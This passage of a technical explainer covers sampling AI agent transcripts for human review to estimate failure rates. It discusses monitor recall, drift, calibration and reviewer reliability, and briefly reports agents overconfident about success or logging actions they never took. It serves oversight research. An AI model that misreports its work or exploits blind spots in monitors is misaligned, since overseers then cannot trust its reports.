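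Sessions that never reach the list are harder to deal with. Montaquila and Kalton note that correcting for such gaps requires information from outside the sample. For example, the invented company might compare its list with billing records and find 100,000 support sessions missing.

### Effective sample size

Unequal weights usually cost some precision. Kish's formula for the effective sample size is

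ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

where the sums run over the reviewed transcripts. If all the weights are equal, the ESS is the number of reviews. If one weight is far larger than the rest, it approaches 1, since a single transcript then decides the result.

With 159 flagged and 841 unflagged reviews, the effective sample size (ESS) from Kish's formula is 874. At 70% recall, though, the sample is as precise as a simple random sample of about 2,400. The ESS is lower because Kish's formula ignores any link between a transcript's weight and whether it is a failure. The sample would be only as precise as 874 random reviews if the monitor flagged sessions at random. A low ESS is a good warning that a few transcripts dominate the estimate, but it doesn't measure how much the risk scores improve precision.

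### Auditors and the sampling of dollars

Financial auditors worked on a version of this problem before machine-learning models existed to produce risk scores. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, from National Academies Press, traces their method to Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, who developed it with the Princeton statistician Frederick Stephan and described it in 1963. A. van Heerden had published a similar procedure in 1961, but American accountants were slow to hear of it.

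In monetary-unit sampling, auditors treat each dollar in the accounts as a separate item. They keep a running total of the recorded amounts, pick dollars at fixed intervals along it, and select the entry that contains each one. An entry of $800 is therefore eight times as likely to be picked as one of $100, and any entry larger than the interval is certain to be included. Entries of zero can never be picked, so auditors check them separately.

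For each selected dollar, the auditor records the entry's taint, which is the error divided by the recorded amount. The estimated total error is

total error = (total recorded amount / number of dollars drawn) × sum of the taints

National Academies Press gives a made-up ledger with entries of $300, $800, $600, $200 and $100 and respective overstatements of $30, $40, $60, $50 and $100. If an auditor samples four dollars at intervals of $500, the estimated total error is $150, $175, $250, $225 or $600, depending on where the first dollar falls. These estimates are equally likely, and their average is $280, which is the true total error. The $600 estimate comes from samples that include the $100 entry, which is entirely wrong.

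Larger entries were more likely to be wrong in one set of audits of money owed by customers. The median error rate was 2.4% by entry and 4.0% by dollar. Neither figure is typical, because the researchers had chosen accounts with many errors. But the pattern is a reason to look at large sums first.

Stringer also wanted a sensible answer for samples that contained no errors. One existing method estimated the correct total from the average audited amount, so two error-free samples could give different results only because one contained larger invoices. Stringer argued that an auditor should draw the same conclusion from both. Stringer's method puts an upper limit on the total error even when the sample contains no errors, but it assumes that errors are overstatements no larger than the recorded amount.

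That assumption is also the method's weak point, because selection depends on the company's own records, and some of those records are wrong. If a clerk records a debt of $10,000 as $100, the entry gets a hundredth of the chance of being selected that it should have had. A monitor creates the same problem when it gives a failed session a low risk score.

Tax examiners use sampling too, and those at the US Internal Revenue Service have done so since the 1970s to estimate how much of a claimed expense to disallow. They usually want a lower limit, a figure that the true adjustment is unlikely to fall below, whereas an accounting firm usually wants an upper limit on the overstatement. An agent company that promises customers a maximum failure rate also needs an upper limit.

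A company could sample its purchasing agents' sessions in proportion to the amount spent. A $5,000 flight would then be a hundred times as likely to reach a reviewer as a $50 order of stationery. Each session's taint is the fraction of its money that was misspent, and the average taint in the sample would estimate that fraction for all the money spent. To estimate the share of sessions that failed, the team would weight each transcript by one over its probability of being sampled, so the flight would count a hundredth as much as the stationery.

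### Why a floor matters

*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) combined dollar sampling with labels from AI models to estimate how much private grant money US universities received for research. Tax filings described the grants in 121,070 distinct phrases. One of them, the single word "Education", covered $13.9 billion. A rule-based classifier and three language models labelled every phrase, and people read a sample of 651, chosen so that phrases covering more money were more likely to be included.

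Koomullil tested eight ways of predicting from the machine labels which phrases referred to research. Used alone, they gave totals ranging from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion. After correction with the weighted human-checked sample, which was drawn with known probabilities, all eight totals were within $0.4 billion of one another.

The study also tried choosing phrases for review by both money and the predicted chance of a labelling error. In a replay of labels already collected, this cut the typical error of the estimated total by 42% at 100 labels, compared with sampling by money alone. But when some inclusion probabilities were close to zero, the intervals contained the true total less often than they should have. With a poorly calibrated predictor, the method did worse than sampling by money alone. Setting a minimum inclusion probability for every phrase improved the intervals and reduced,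 but did not remove, the damage from bad predictions.

The invented company's intervals can fail for a similar reason. At 70% recall, reviewers find no failures in the 841 unflagged transcripts they read in about 16% of weeks. A typical estimate in such a week is 0.50%, and the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.37% to 0.64%, which leaves out the true rate of 0.72%. The formula treats all unflagged sessions as if none had failed. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 841 transcripts is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.36% among all unflagged sessions.

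Drawing part of the sample at random from all sessions is an easy way to give every session a minimum inclusion probability. If the company drew 500 transcripts this way and chose the other 500 by risk, every session would have at least a 0.05% chance of being selected, and no transcript could count as more than 2,000 sessions.

### Pinterest's daily sample

Dobi and colleagues describe a system that has applied these ideas daily for more than a year. It works as follows for each policy.

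1. It lists everything that users viewed that day, with the number of views and a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. An item with no score gets a stand-in, such as the day's median.

2. It gives each item a weight:

   weight = viewsᵃ × (scoreᵇ + floor)

In production both exponents are 1, so an item's weight is roughly its views times its risk score. The floor, a small positive number, keeps every item's weight above zero.

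3. It divides each weight by the sum of all the weights to get p, the item's chance of selection on a single draw.

4. For each item it draws a random number U between 0 and 1, computes −log(U)/weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results. Items with large weights tend to get small results. The program can go through tens of millions of items one at a time without holding them all in memory.

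5. It saves the sampled items with their weights, along with the cut-off from step 4, from which the team can work out approximate inclusion probabilities later.

6. A language model labels the sample, and people check some of the labels. The estimated prevalence is

   prevalence = Σ(views × label / p) / Σ(views / p)

   where the label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

Views cancel because they appear in both the weight and the estimate. In production, a sampled item counts in inverse proportion to the sum of its risk score and the floor, so an item scored 0.1 counts about nine times as much as one scored 0.9. An agent company that counts each session once could use the same formula with views set to 1.

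The system can also use the same sample to estimate prevalence by country, part of the site or age of content, because it saves how many of each item's views came from each segment.

Using the risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample 6.0-fold, 11.4-fold and 10.8-fold in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. These results come from live traffic, but Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, and a sample with more violations does not always give a more precise estimate. The labelling budgets are also very different from a human review team's. Typical settings use 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, which is affordable only because a model does most of the labelling.

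### Too much weight on the score

Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, 0.5% of them violations, to test how strongly a sample should favour risky items. They varied only the exponent on the risk score and drew 500 samples of 10,000 items for each value.

| Score exponent | Violations in the sample | ESS as a share of the sample | Interval width (exponent 1 = 1.0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
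| 0 (score ignored) | 0.5% | 100% | about 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.9% | 43% | 1.0 |
| 2 | not stated | 8% | about 0.85 |
| 4 | 20% | 1% | 2.9 |

Raising the exponent on the score from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by 46%. At 4, a fifth of the sample consisted of violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1. With an exponent of 4, an item scored 0.9 is about 6,600 times as likely to be picked as an equally popular one scored 0.1. The few low-scoring items that are picked therefore get enormous weights and determine the estimate. The estimates at this setting were also 7.5% too high on average. Dobi and colleagues attribute this to the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio, which divides one weighted sum by another, is only approximately unbiased, and becomes unstable when the ESS is tiny.

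They recommend the smallest exponent that yields enough violations while keeping the effective sample size above a target. An agent company that does this will get fewer failures in its sample than the monitor could supply. Engineers who want more examples can take extra transcripts from the alert queue and leave them out of the estimate.

### When the risk score gets worse

A traffic shift can make risk scores less informative. Dobi and colleagues simulated this by making the scores of violations and harmless items overlap more, without changing the items or their labels.

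| Quality of the score | Average error of the estimate | Interval width | Violations in the sample | ESS as a share of the sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | −0.2% | 1.00 | 1.9% | 43% |
| Moderately degraded | 0.0% | 1.27 | 1.2% | 43% |
| Severely degraded | +0.2% | 1.63 | 0.8% | 49% |

The errors are relative to the true prevalence and small enough to be chance. The intervals widened by 27% and 63%, so a worse score made the estimate less precise but did not bias it. Even with the severely degraded score, the interval was about 12% narrower than when the score was ignored. The ESS did not indicate a problem because it depends only on the weights, which is why Pinterest's dashboards also track the number of violations found.

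In production, Pinterest compares estimates made with the old and new scores whenever it updates the scoring model. Dobi and colleagues report modest changes in interval width and no jumps in prevalence, which fits the simulation. The simulated drift was fairly mild, though, since violations still scored higher on average than harmless items. After a real shift, a new kind of failure could score lower than ordinary sessions.

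The invented company can expect the same pattern. Suppose it keeps 159 flagged and 841 unflagged reviews after the shift.

| Invented company, after the shift | Recall 70% | Recall 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures found among 159 flagged transcripts | 40.1 | 17.2 |
| Failures found among 841 unflagged transcripts | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| Unweighted failure rate in the sample | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Weighted estimate, on average | 0.72% | 0.72% |
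| Standard error | 0.17 points | 0.25 points |

When recall drops, failures move from transcripts that each count as 126 to transcripts that each count as 1,165, and the weighted total stays at 7,200. A team that forgot to apply the weights would see the failure rate in its sample halve and might conclude that the agent had improved.

If the monitor's recall is 30%, the sample is still slightly more precise than a simple random one, whose standard error is 0.27 points. It becomes less precise only if recall falls below about 16%. Even a monitor that caught no failures would raise the standard error only to 0.29 points, because most of the reviews go to unflagged transcripts.

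A sample that leans harder on the monitor has much more to lose.

| Flagged / unflagged reviews | ESS | Failures found, recall 70% | Standard error, recall 70% | Failures found, recall 30% | Standard error, recall 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 / 980 | 1,000 | 7 | 0.24 points | 7 | 0.26 points |
| 159 / 841 | 874 | 42 | 0.17 points | 21 | 0.25 points |
| 500 / 500 | 520 | 127 | 0.21 points | 57 | 0.31 points |
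| 900 / 100 | 104 | 227 | 0.46 points | 98 | 0.70 points |

If the company reviews 900 flagged transcripts, it finds the most failures but gets the least precise estimate of its failure rate. At 70% recall, an even split finds three times as many failures as the 159/841 sample and is only slightly less precise, so it could be a reasonable choice for a team that also needs examples. At 30% recall, however, an even split gives a less precise estimate than simple random sampling.

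These estimates stay unbiased because people read a new sample from the current traffic. A method that relies on the monitor's past accuracy has no such protection. Sadinle, Bouyarmane and colleagues, in *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring*, describe a way for Amazon to track defective product listings without auditing listings each time. Auditors measure a classifier's recall and false alarm rate once, and the team then corrects later counts with the formula

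true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

This saves a lot of reading if the classifier's error rates stay the same, an assumption that Sadinle and colleagues state. At the invented company, the shift changes those rates. Before the shift, the monitor's recall is 70% and it flags 1.81% of the sessions that are fine. It flags 2% of all sessions both before and after, so the formula gives a failure rate of 0.28% in both periods, even though the true rate rises to 0.72%.

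### Combining strata with risk weights

Stratified importance sampling combines strata with importance (risk-weighted) sampling. It first fixes the number of transcripts from each stratum, then uses risk scores to choose them. In the version that Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested at Amazon, each stratum gets reviews in proportion to its size, and the estimate is

R̂ = Σ s × (1/n) Σ y/(N × q)

The outer sum runs over the strata, and the inner sum runs over the n transcripts drawn from each stratum. Here s is the stratum's share of all sessions, N is the number of sessions in it, and q is the chance of picking a given transcript on one draw within the stratum. If all transcripts within each stratum are equally likely to be picked, N × q is 1 and the formula becomes the usual one for stratified sampling.

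They tested it on six datasets by repeatedly drawing samples from cases whose labels they already knew. The table shows the gain, which is the squared error with simple random sampling divided by the squared error with this method. A gain of 2 means the method would need roughly half as many labels for the same accuracy.

| Dataset | Classifier's error rate | Labels | Gain, plain importance sampling | Gain, stratified importance sampling |
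| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast tumours | 2.5% | 50 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Pen-written digits | 3.8% | 40 | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| Pen-written digits | 3.8% | 80 | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Credit card defaults | 18.9% | 500 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| MNIST (images of digits) | 1.0% | 100 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 18.8% | 200 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 18.8% | 750 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
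| Proprietary | 0.44% | 500 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary | 0.44% | 2,500 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The proprietary dataset is the closest to an agent audit because errors are so rare. With 500 labels, the combined method was as precise as random sampling with about 3,200. Its advantage over plain importance sampling disappeared at 2,500 labels, although the differences there and on CIFAR10 at 750 labels are well within the margin of error. The combined method lost more clearly to plain importance sampling on pen-written digits at 80 labels. The appendix reports smaller gains there with different settings, 1.65 and 1.13, but plain importance sampling still comes out ahead.

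The credit card result looks better in the table than it should because the table uses 500 labels, which gave the best result of the eight sample sizes in the appendix. At four of the other sizes, the combined method did slightly worse than simple random sampling. The large gains came from datasets with rare errors, which is encouraging for agent companies, but none of the tests simulated a traffic shift.

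The method's main drawback is that proportional allocation doesn't give risky strata extra reviews. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro chose it because Neyman allocation requires the spread in each stratum, which a team without labels can't estimate. If the invented company used flagged and unflagged sessions as its strata, only 20 of its 1,000 reviews would go to flagged transcripts. At 70% recall, the standard error would be 0.24 points, compared with 0.18 for plain importance sampling that picked 159 flagged transcripts on average.

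Marsigli and Lopez de Haro give a formula for when the combined method beats plain importance sampling, but it gives the wrong answer in this case. Their proof assumes that the weighted results in a stratum average out to that stratum's error rate. Under plain importance sampling, this is true only if the method draws from each stratum in proportion to its size. Their comparison with ordinary stratified sampling doesn't have this problem. It shows that the combined method does better if the risk scores reduce the variance within strata on average, so useful scores for coding sessions could make up for poor ones in customer support.

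A company that wants to combine the two should therefore form the strata by something other than risk, such as the kind of task, and use the monitor's scores within each stratum. That guarantees that reviewers read some customer support transcripts every week, even if the monitor gives all of them low scores.

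## Should reviewers read the transcripts a model is least sure about?

If a monitor turns its risk scores into probabilities of failure, it is least sure about the sessions near 50%. Reading those transcripts is a good way to improve the monitor. It can also help estimate the failure rate, but only if a computer draws the transcripts with known probabilities. Even then, the usual uncertainty score relies too heavily on the monitor when failures are rare.

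### Training a monitor or measuring a rate

In active learning, a team trains a model, has people label the cases it is least sure about, and then retrains it. If the model gives a session a 1% or 99% chance of failure, a reviewer's label will probably match the prediction, so reading the session adds little. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) adapts this idea to estimating a quantity such as a rate, and calls the method active inference. People still label mostly uncertain cases, but the computer must pick each case at random with a known probability.

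Labels chosen for active learning can't simply be averaged to estimate the overall failure rate. Suppose that after the shift, the invented company's staff read the 1,000 transcripts with scores closest to 50%. If the monitor's probabilities are right, about 500 of these transcripts will be failures, which is a rate of 50%, compared with a true rate of 0.72%. Inverse-probability weighting could correct this only if every transcript had some chance of being selected.

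When failures are rare, nearly all the predicted probabilities of failure are below 50%, and ranking sessions by uncertainty is almost the same as ranking them by risk. The two rankings differ only in where they place the few sessions above 50%. A session with a 95% chance of failure is urgent for a team that reverses wrong payments, but it adds little to the monitor's training.

### Correcting the monitor's predictions

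In prediction-powered inference, the team averages the monitor's predictions over all sessions, including those that nobody reads. People then label a random sample to measure how far off the predictions are, and the team corrects the average by that amount.

If the invented company counts each flag as a prediction of failure, the average prediction is 2%. At 70% recall, the flags include 14,960 false alarms and miss 2,160 failures, so they overcount failures by 12,800 sessions, or 1.28 percentage points. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would contain about 15 false alarms and two misses. Subtracting 1.28 percentage points from 2% gives the true failure rate, 0.72%.

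The estimate is right on average even when the monitor is bad, but a bad monitor makes it less precise. Here the standard error is 0.41 points, compared with 0.27 for a simple random sample that ignores the monitor. The flags are wrong more often than sessions fail, so correcting them adds more noise than it removes.

One remedy is power tuning, which *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) uses. It multiplies every prediction by a number λ, chosen to minimise the variance of the estimate. The best λ here is about 0.25, the share of flagged sessions that really are failures. This lowers the standard error to 0.24 points, the same as about 1,200 random reviews would give without predictions.

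### Which sessions should get the higher chances?

Prediction-powered inference gives every session the same inclusion probability. Active inference lets it vary. With y = 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, ŷ for the model's prediction, π for the inclusion probability and I = 1 if reviewers read the transcript, the estimate from N sessions is

R̂ = (1/N) Σ [ŷ + (y − ŷ) × I/π]

The formula uses the prediction for every session and, if reviewers read the session, adds the prediction's error multiplied by 1/π. This applies inverse-probability weighting to the monitor's errors instead of to the failures, so the estimate is unbiased for the same reason.

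When reviewers read only a small share of the traffic, the squared standard error is approximately

Variance ≈ (1/N²) Σ e²/π

where e² is the expected squared error of the prediction for that session. Raising one session's inclusion probability by a tiny amount δ lowers its term by about δ × e²/π². If this saving were larger for session A than for session B, the team could move some probability from B to A and get a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews. Under the best plan no such move helps, so e²/π² is the same for every session. In other words, π is proportional to e, the typical size of the model's error.

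If the prediction is a correct probability p, then e = √(p(1 − p)), which is the standard deviation used in Neyman allocation. At 70% recall, flagged sessions have a 25% chance of failure and unflagged ones have a 0.22% chance, so reviewers should again be about nine times as likely to read a flagged session as an unflagged one.

Zrnic and Candès use a different score for yes-or-no labels, 2 × min(p, 1 − p). For rare failures this is 2p, which makes a flagged session 114 times as likely to be picked as an unflagged one. The invented company would read about 700 flagged and 300 unflagged transcripts and find about 177 failures, but its standard error would be 0.27 points, the same as for a simple random sample. The two standard errors match whenever the probabilities are correct and all below 50%, because setting π proportional to p in the variance formula gives R(1 − R)/n, the variance of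 a simple random sample with n reviews. Drawing the same 1,000 reviews in proportion to √(p(1 − p)) would give a standard error of 0.17 points.

### How many labels does it save?

Zrnic and Candès tested active inference on data whose labels they already had, revealing each label only when the method selected it. They used a Pew Research Center survey conducted after the 2020 US presidential election, 2019 Californian census data, and protein measurements. The table shows how many fewer labels active inference needed for an equally narrow confidence interval.

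| What they estimated | Saving compared with random labels alone | Saving compared with random labels plus predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of Biden's political messaging | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Trump's political messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relation between age and income | about 80% | over 60% |
| Relation between a chemical change in proteins and their structure | over 75% | 20–25% |

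For three of the four, most of the saving came from the predictions. Choosing which cases to label added a smaller saving, and it could also make results worse. When the survey model was trained on only ten people's answers, uncertainty-driven sampling did worse than random sampling with the same predictions. Updating the model after every 100 new answers fixed this, and required 30% to 35% fewer labels than random sampling with the original model.

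Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, address this weakness by choosing a point between uncertainty-driven and uniform sampling. In the version they recommend, the inclusion probability is proportional to

π^(1−ρ)

where π is the original inclusion probability and ρ runs from 0 (fully uncertainty-driven) to 1 (uniform). The team first labels a "burn-in" batch, which counts towards the budget, and uses it to estimate how large the model's errors are for different kinds of case. It then picks the ρ with the lowest predicted variance, allowing for the possibility that these error estimates are themselves wrong by up to a set amount. For rare failures, ρ = 0.5 turns a score proportional to p into one proportional to √p, which is close to the best rule.

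They tried this on the survey and census data and on three sets of texts, where they estimated the share of right-leaning news articles, the effect of hedging on politeness and the share of headlines with misinformation. For the texts, the uncertainty score was the confidence rating that the language model GPT-4o gave its labels. Sampling directly by these ratings often gave wide intervals, because the model was overconfident and some cases had a tiny chance of being selected. The robust version was essentially never worse than either alternative. Its guarantee holds only for large samples and good error estimates, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the allowance for wrong estimates is hard to set.

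Ma and Candès's method, OPAL, fits a smooth curve from uncertainty to inclusion probability, choosing the curve that minimises the estimated variance. In all four tests on real data, OPAL estimated an odds ratio, which compares how common something is in two groups.

| Dataset | Cases available for labelling | Share labelled | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays (enlarged hearts) | 19,596 | 10–20% | Effective sample size up to nearly three times the number of labels |
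| Breast tumour images (an aggressive subtype) | 746 | 20–50% | OPAL did best; sampling in proportion to uncertainty was about as precise as ignoring the predictions |
| News headlines on global warming | about 2,300 | 20–50% | OPAL did best, even without updating the model as labels came in |
| Proteins | 9,802 | 2–20% | Effective sample size at least twice the number of labels for every method that used predictions |

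In the protein test, the 90% intervals from both uncertainty-driven methods sometimes contained the true value less than 90% of the time with fewer than 500 labels. Ma and Candès also simulated poor uncertainty scores. With 2,000 labels and groups of unequal size, OPAL's effective sample size was about 2,750, compared with 3,500 when it was given the true uncertainties. Random sampling with predictions and sampling in proportion to uncertainty both did worse than ignoring the model.

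These savings probably won't carry over in full to agent transcripts. A third of the X-ray patients had enlarged hearts and 17% of the tumours were of the aggressive subtype, but fewer than 1% of the invented company's sessions fail. The company also reads only 0.1% of its sessions. Its flags would save far less reviewing than the best of these results, since even with the ideal split between flagged and unflagged transcripts, its reviews would be about as informative as 2,400 random ones.

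### When the model is confidently wrong

A model may make confident but wrong predictions about sessions unlike any in its training data. Suppose the monitor was trained before customer support traffic arrived, and it assigns every support session almost no chance of failure, so that each has an inclusion probability of 0.0001. Each failure that reviewers find among them then counts as 10,000 sessions, or 1% of the week's traffic, and raises the estimated failure rate by one percentage point.

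Reviewers would read only about 10 of the 100,000 support transcripts. In about 74% of weeks they would find no failures, and the estimated overall failure rate would be about 0.42%, even if the estimates for coding and purchasing were perfect. In 22% of weeks they would find one failure, and the estimate would be 1.42%. In the remaining weeks they would find two or more, and the estimate would be at least 2.42%.

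Mixing in uniform sampling reduces this error, and Zrnic and Candès recommend it, with an even mixture as their default when the model updates during labelling. With that mixture, each support session's inclusion probability would rise to 0.00055, and each sampled failure would represent about 1,800 sessions. Customer support's contribution to the standard error would fall from 0.55 to 0.23 points. A simple random sample would reduce it to 0.17.

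A team using robust sampling might not detect the problem. Old labels contain no support sessions, so the team would need a burn-in batch from the new traffic. A random batch of 200 transcripts has a 55% chance of containing no failed support session, in which case the monitor would seem to be right about customer support. The allowance for wrong error estimates might still move the plan closer to uniform sampling, but Li and colleagues tune that allowance on the same kind of labels. Their experiments produced poor scores by using small training sets and an overconfident language model, rather than by introducing a new kind of case. In the first weeks after a shift, a fixed minimum inclusion probability is safer than one that depends on the monitor's record.

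### Where can an uncertainty score come from?

Most research on uncertainty in agents is about predicting whether the agent will complete its task. Such predictions are only a rough guide for an audit, since an agent can complete a purchase and still break a rule about asking for consent.

The easiest score to obtain is a model's own estimate of the chance of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked a second copy of each model to review the finished work and estimate the chance that it was correct. All three models now have newer successors.

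| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a more worrying score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For sampling, these low values are a bigger problem than the overconfidence. A team can correct consistent overconfidence by comparing the model's estimates with actual outcomes, which almost eliminated the average gap between them for GPT-5.2-Codex, but no rescaling can make the scores rank sessions better.

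Telling the reviewing model to look for bugs helped somewhat. In one case, a model gave an 85% chance of success to a small patch meant to add an identifier to search results. When told to look for bugs, it found that the results would still omit the identifier and lowered its estimate to 25%, and the patch did fail. Across all the tasks, this instruction raised the AUROC to 0.64 for Claude and 0.57 for Gemini but did not raise it for GPT. With only 100 tasks, the gains could be due to chance.

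Training may also make an agent's stated confidence more reliable. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training that rewards an agent when the confidence it states at each step matches the eventual outcome, and reports that this made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal of failure. To train an agent this way, a company would need a dependable record of outcomes, which for broken rules would come mostly from reviewers' verdicts.

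Another sign of uncertainty is disagreement between judge models that read the same transcript. It works only if the judges make different mistakes. Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict, before any work began, whether an attempt at each task would succeed. The models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. Sampling by disagreement would have directed reviewers away from most of the errors. When the models looked for bugs in finished work, they agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right.

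Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, found that adding judges can reduce accuracy. In two tests, one on comparisons of chatbot answers and one on summaries, a panel of all seven judges predicted the human labels less accurately than the best single judge. They suggest using a small labelled sample to check whether each new judge adds information the others don't, because a second prompt to a similar model may add almost none. They studied single answers rather than agent sessions, and used disagreement to choose which judges to call, not which cases people should read.

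### Measuring uncertainty over a whole session

An agent can write fluent, confident sentences while it repeats the same failed search. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, therefore combine four warning signs: improbable wording, repetition, a mismatch between a tool call and its result, and a mismatch between the agent's message and the user's reply. At each step, TRACER keeps only the largest of these after weighting them. The score for the session is

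score = (1 − w) × average of the worst steps + w × worst step

where w is between 0 and 1. Averaging over every step would hide a single serious breakdown in a long session.

TRACER was tested on τ²-bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer-service benchmark, with three models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. It did best in all nine combinations of model and task type, with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.51 for the agent's stated confidence and 0.61 for semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty about the meaning of an answer rather than its wording.

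This is the strongest evidence for any of these scores on agent sessions, but it covers only how well TRACER ranks the sessions. A TRACER score is not a probability, so a team would need labels to convert it into an expected error. In their main results, Tayebati and colleagues also didn't test TRACER on a kind of task they had left out when tuning the weights. Like the rules in *Signals*, TRACER could miss a fluent but wrong answer.

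### Do the probabilities hold up on new tasks?

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) tested this directly in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*. They summarised each agent run in 48 measurements of the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, such as how these probabilities changed from step to step. They then fitted a simple formula that turned the measurements into a probability of success, and applied it to other benchmarks without refitting. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of runs that succeeded.

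| Fitted on | Applied to | Calibration error | Error if fitted on the new task | AUROC | AUROC if fitted on the new task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | HotpotQA (linked factual questions) | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exams) | MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
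| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Seven benchmarks together | GAIA (assistant tasks with tools) | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The formula worked well on similar tasks but badly on some unfamiliar ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, its probabilities were wrong by 50 percentage points on average, yet they ranked the runs as accurately as a formula fitted on that exam did. A team could fix this kind of error by using some new labels to rescale the probabilities. On GPQA, the ranking also got worse, which rescaling would not fix.

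Fitting on seven benchmarks at once gave the best calibration on GAIA, better than fitting on GAIA itself, although the ranking was slightly worse. This is encouraging for companies with varied past traffic, but the invented company had only coding and purchasing to learn from before customer support arrived.

A new underlying model can also make the predicted probabilities less accurate. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) used 4,989 runs by ten coding agents on the same 500 tasks, training predictors on some agents and applying them to agents left out of training. Calibration did not break down generally, but two errors persisted through every check on these tasks. The predictors were about 14 points too confident that GPT-5-mini would succeed and 11 points too confident that Claude Opus 4.6 would fail. A second benchmark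 did not confirm either error, though the success predictor was never confident enough there to be tested. A company that changes its agent's model should therefore compare the predicted probabilities with a random sample of the new model's sessions, even if earlier changes caused no trouble.

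## How far can the reviewers' verdicts be trusted?

The calculations so far assume that every reviewer's verdict is correct. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for how a team picked its transcripts, but it also magnifies reviewers' mistakes. If a reviewer misses a failure in an unflagged transcript that represents 1,165 sessions, the estimate will be 1,165 failures lower.

### Why transcripts are hard to judge

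Long transcripts take a lot of time to review. For *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing model judges, annotators took about 20 minutes per transcript on customer-service tasks and 30 minutes on coding tasks, even though a model had already marked the suspected errors. Reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of agents for industrial work, took 8 to 12 minutes. At 20 minutes each, the invented company's 1,000 weekly transcripts would take 333 hours to review, which is full-time work for more than eight people.

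People often skim agents' work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers said they spot-checked their agents rather than reviewing everything, and a small study in which four engineers paid less attention as a task went on.

The decisive mistake can also be far from the end of the transcript. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed transcripts averaging 156 steps. Typically, another 48 steps followed the mistake that caused the failure. In one case, an AI travel agent treated nightly room prices as the total for two nights. It later corrected a different error in the budget but not the lodging figure, so a reviewer who began at the end would have seen a budget that seemed to have been checked.

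*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical agents, examines cases where an agent reaches the right result by the wrong process.

Some judgements need knowledge that no transcript contains. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) compared what code reviewers want to know with what an agent's transcript records. A transcript shows directly which model and prompt produced the code, but it can't supply specialist expertise. Even if it records a passed test, the reviewer has to judge whether the test covered the change.

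### Do reviewers agree, and are they right?

Reviewers agree fairly well on whether an agent finished its task. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of annotators gave the same answer for 89% to 99% of transcripts, depending on the agent. They agree much less on where an agent went wrong. Zhang and colleagues compared 310 pairs of annotations. The steps marked as the root cause were the same in 40% of pairs and more than 20 steps apart in 38%.

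Raw agreement is misleading when failures are rare. Two reviewers who each marked 0.72% of transcripts as failures at random would agree on 98.6% of them. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement on a scale where random verdicts would score 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* reports a kappa of 0.77 to 0.88 for whether the agent completed its task. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators looked for individual faulty steps in 50 failed transcripts and scored 0.54 on a version of kappa for more than two people. Agreement on whether an agent broke a rule probably depends on how precisely the company wrote the rule.

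Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who checked a web-browsing agent's work. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent had guessed the youth price, and only three of those participants noticed. Another participant believed a log that listed three items added to a food order, although the cart had only two.

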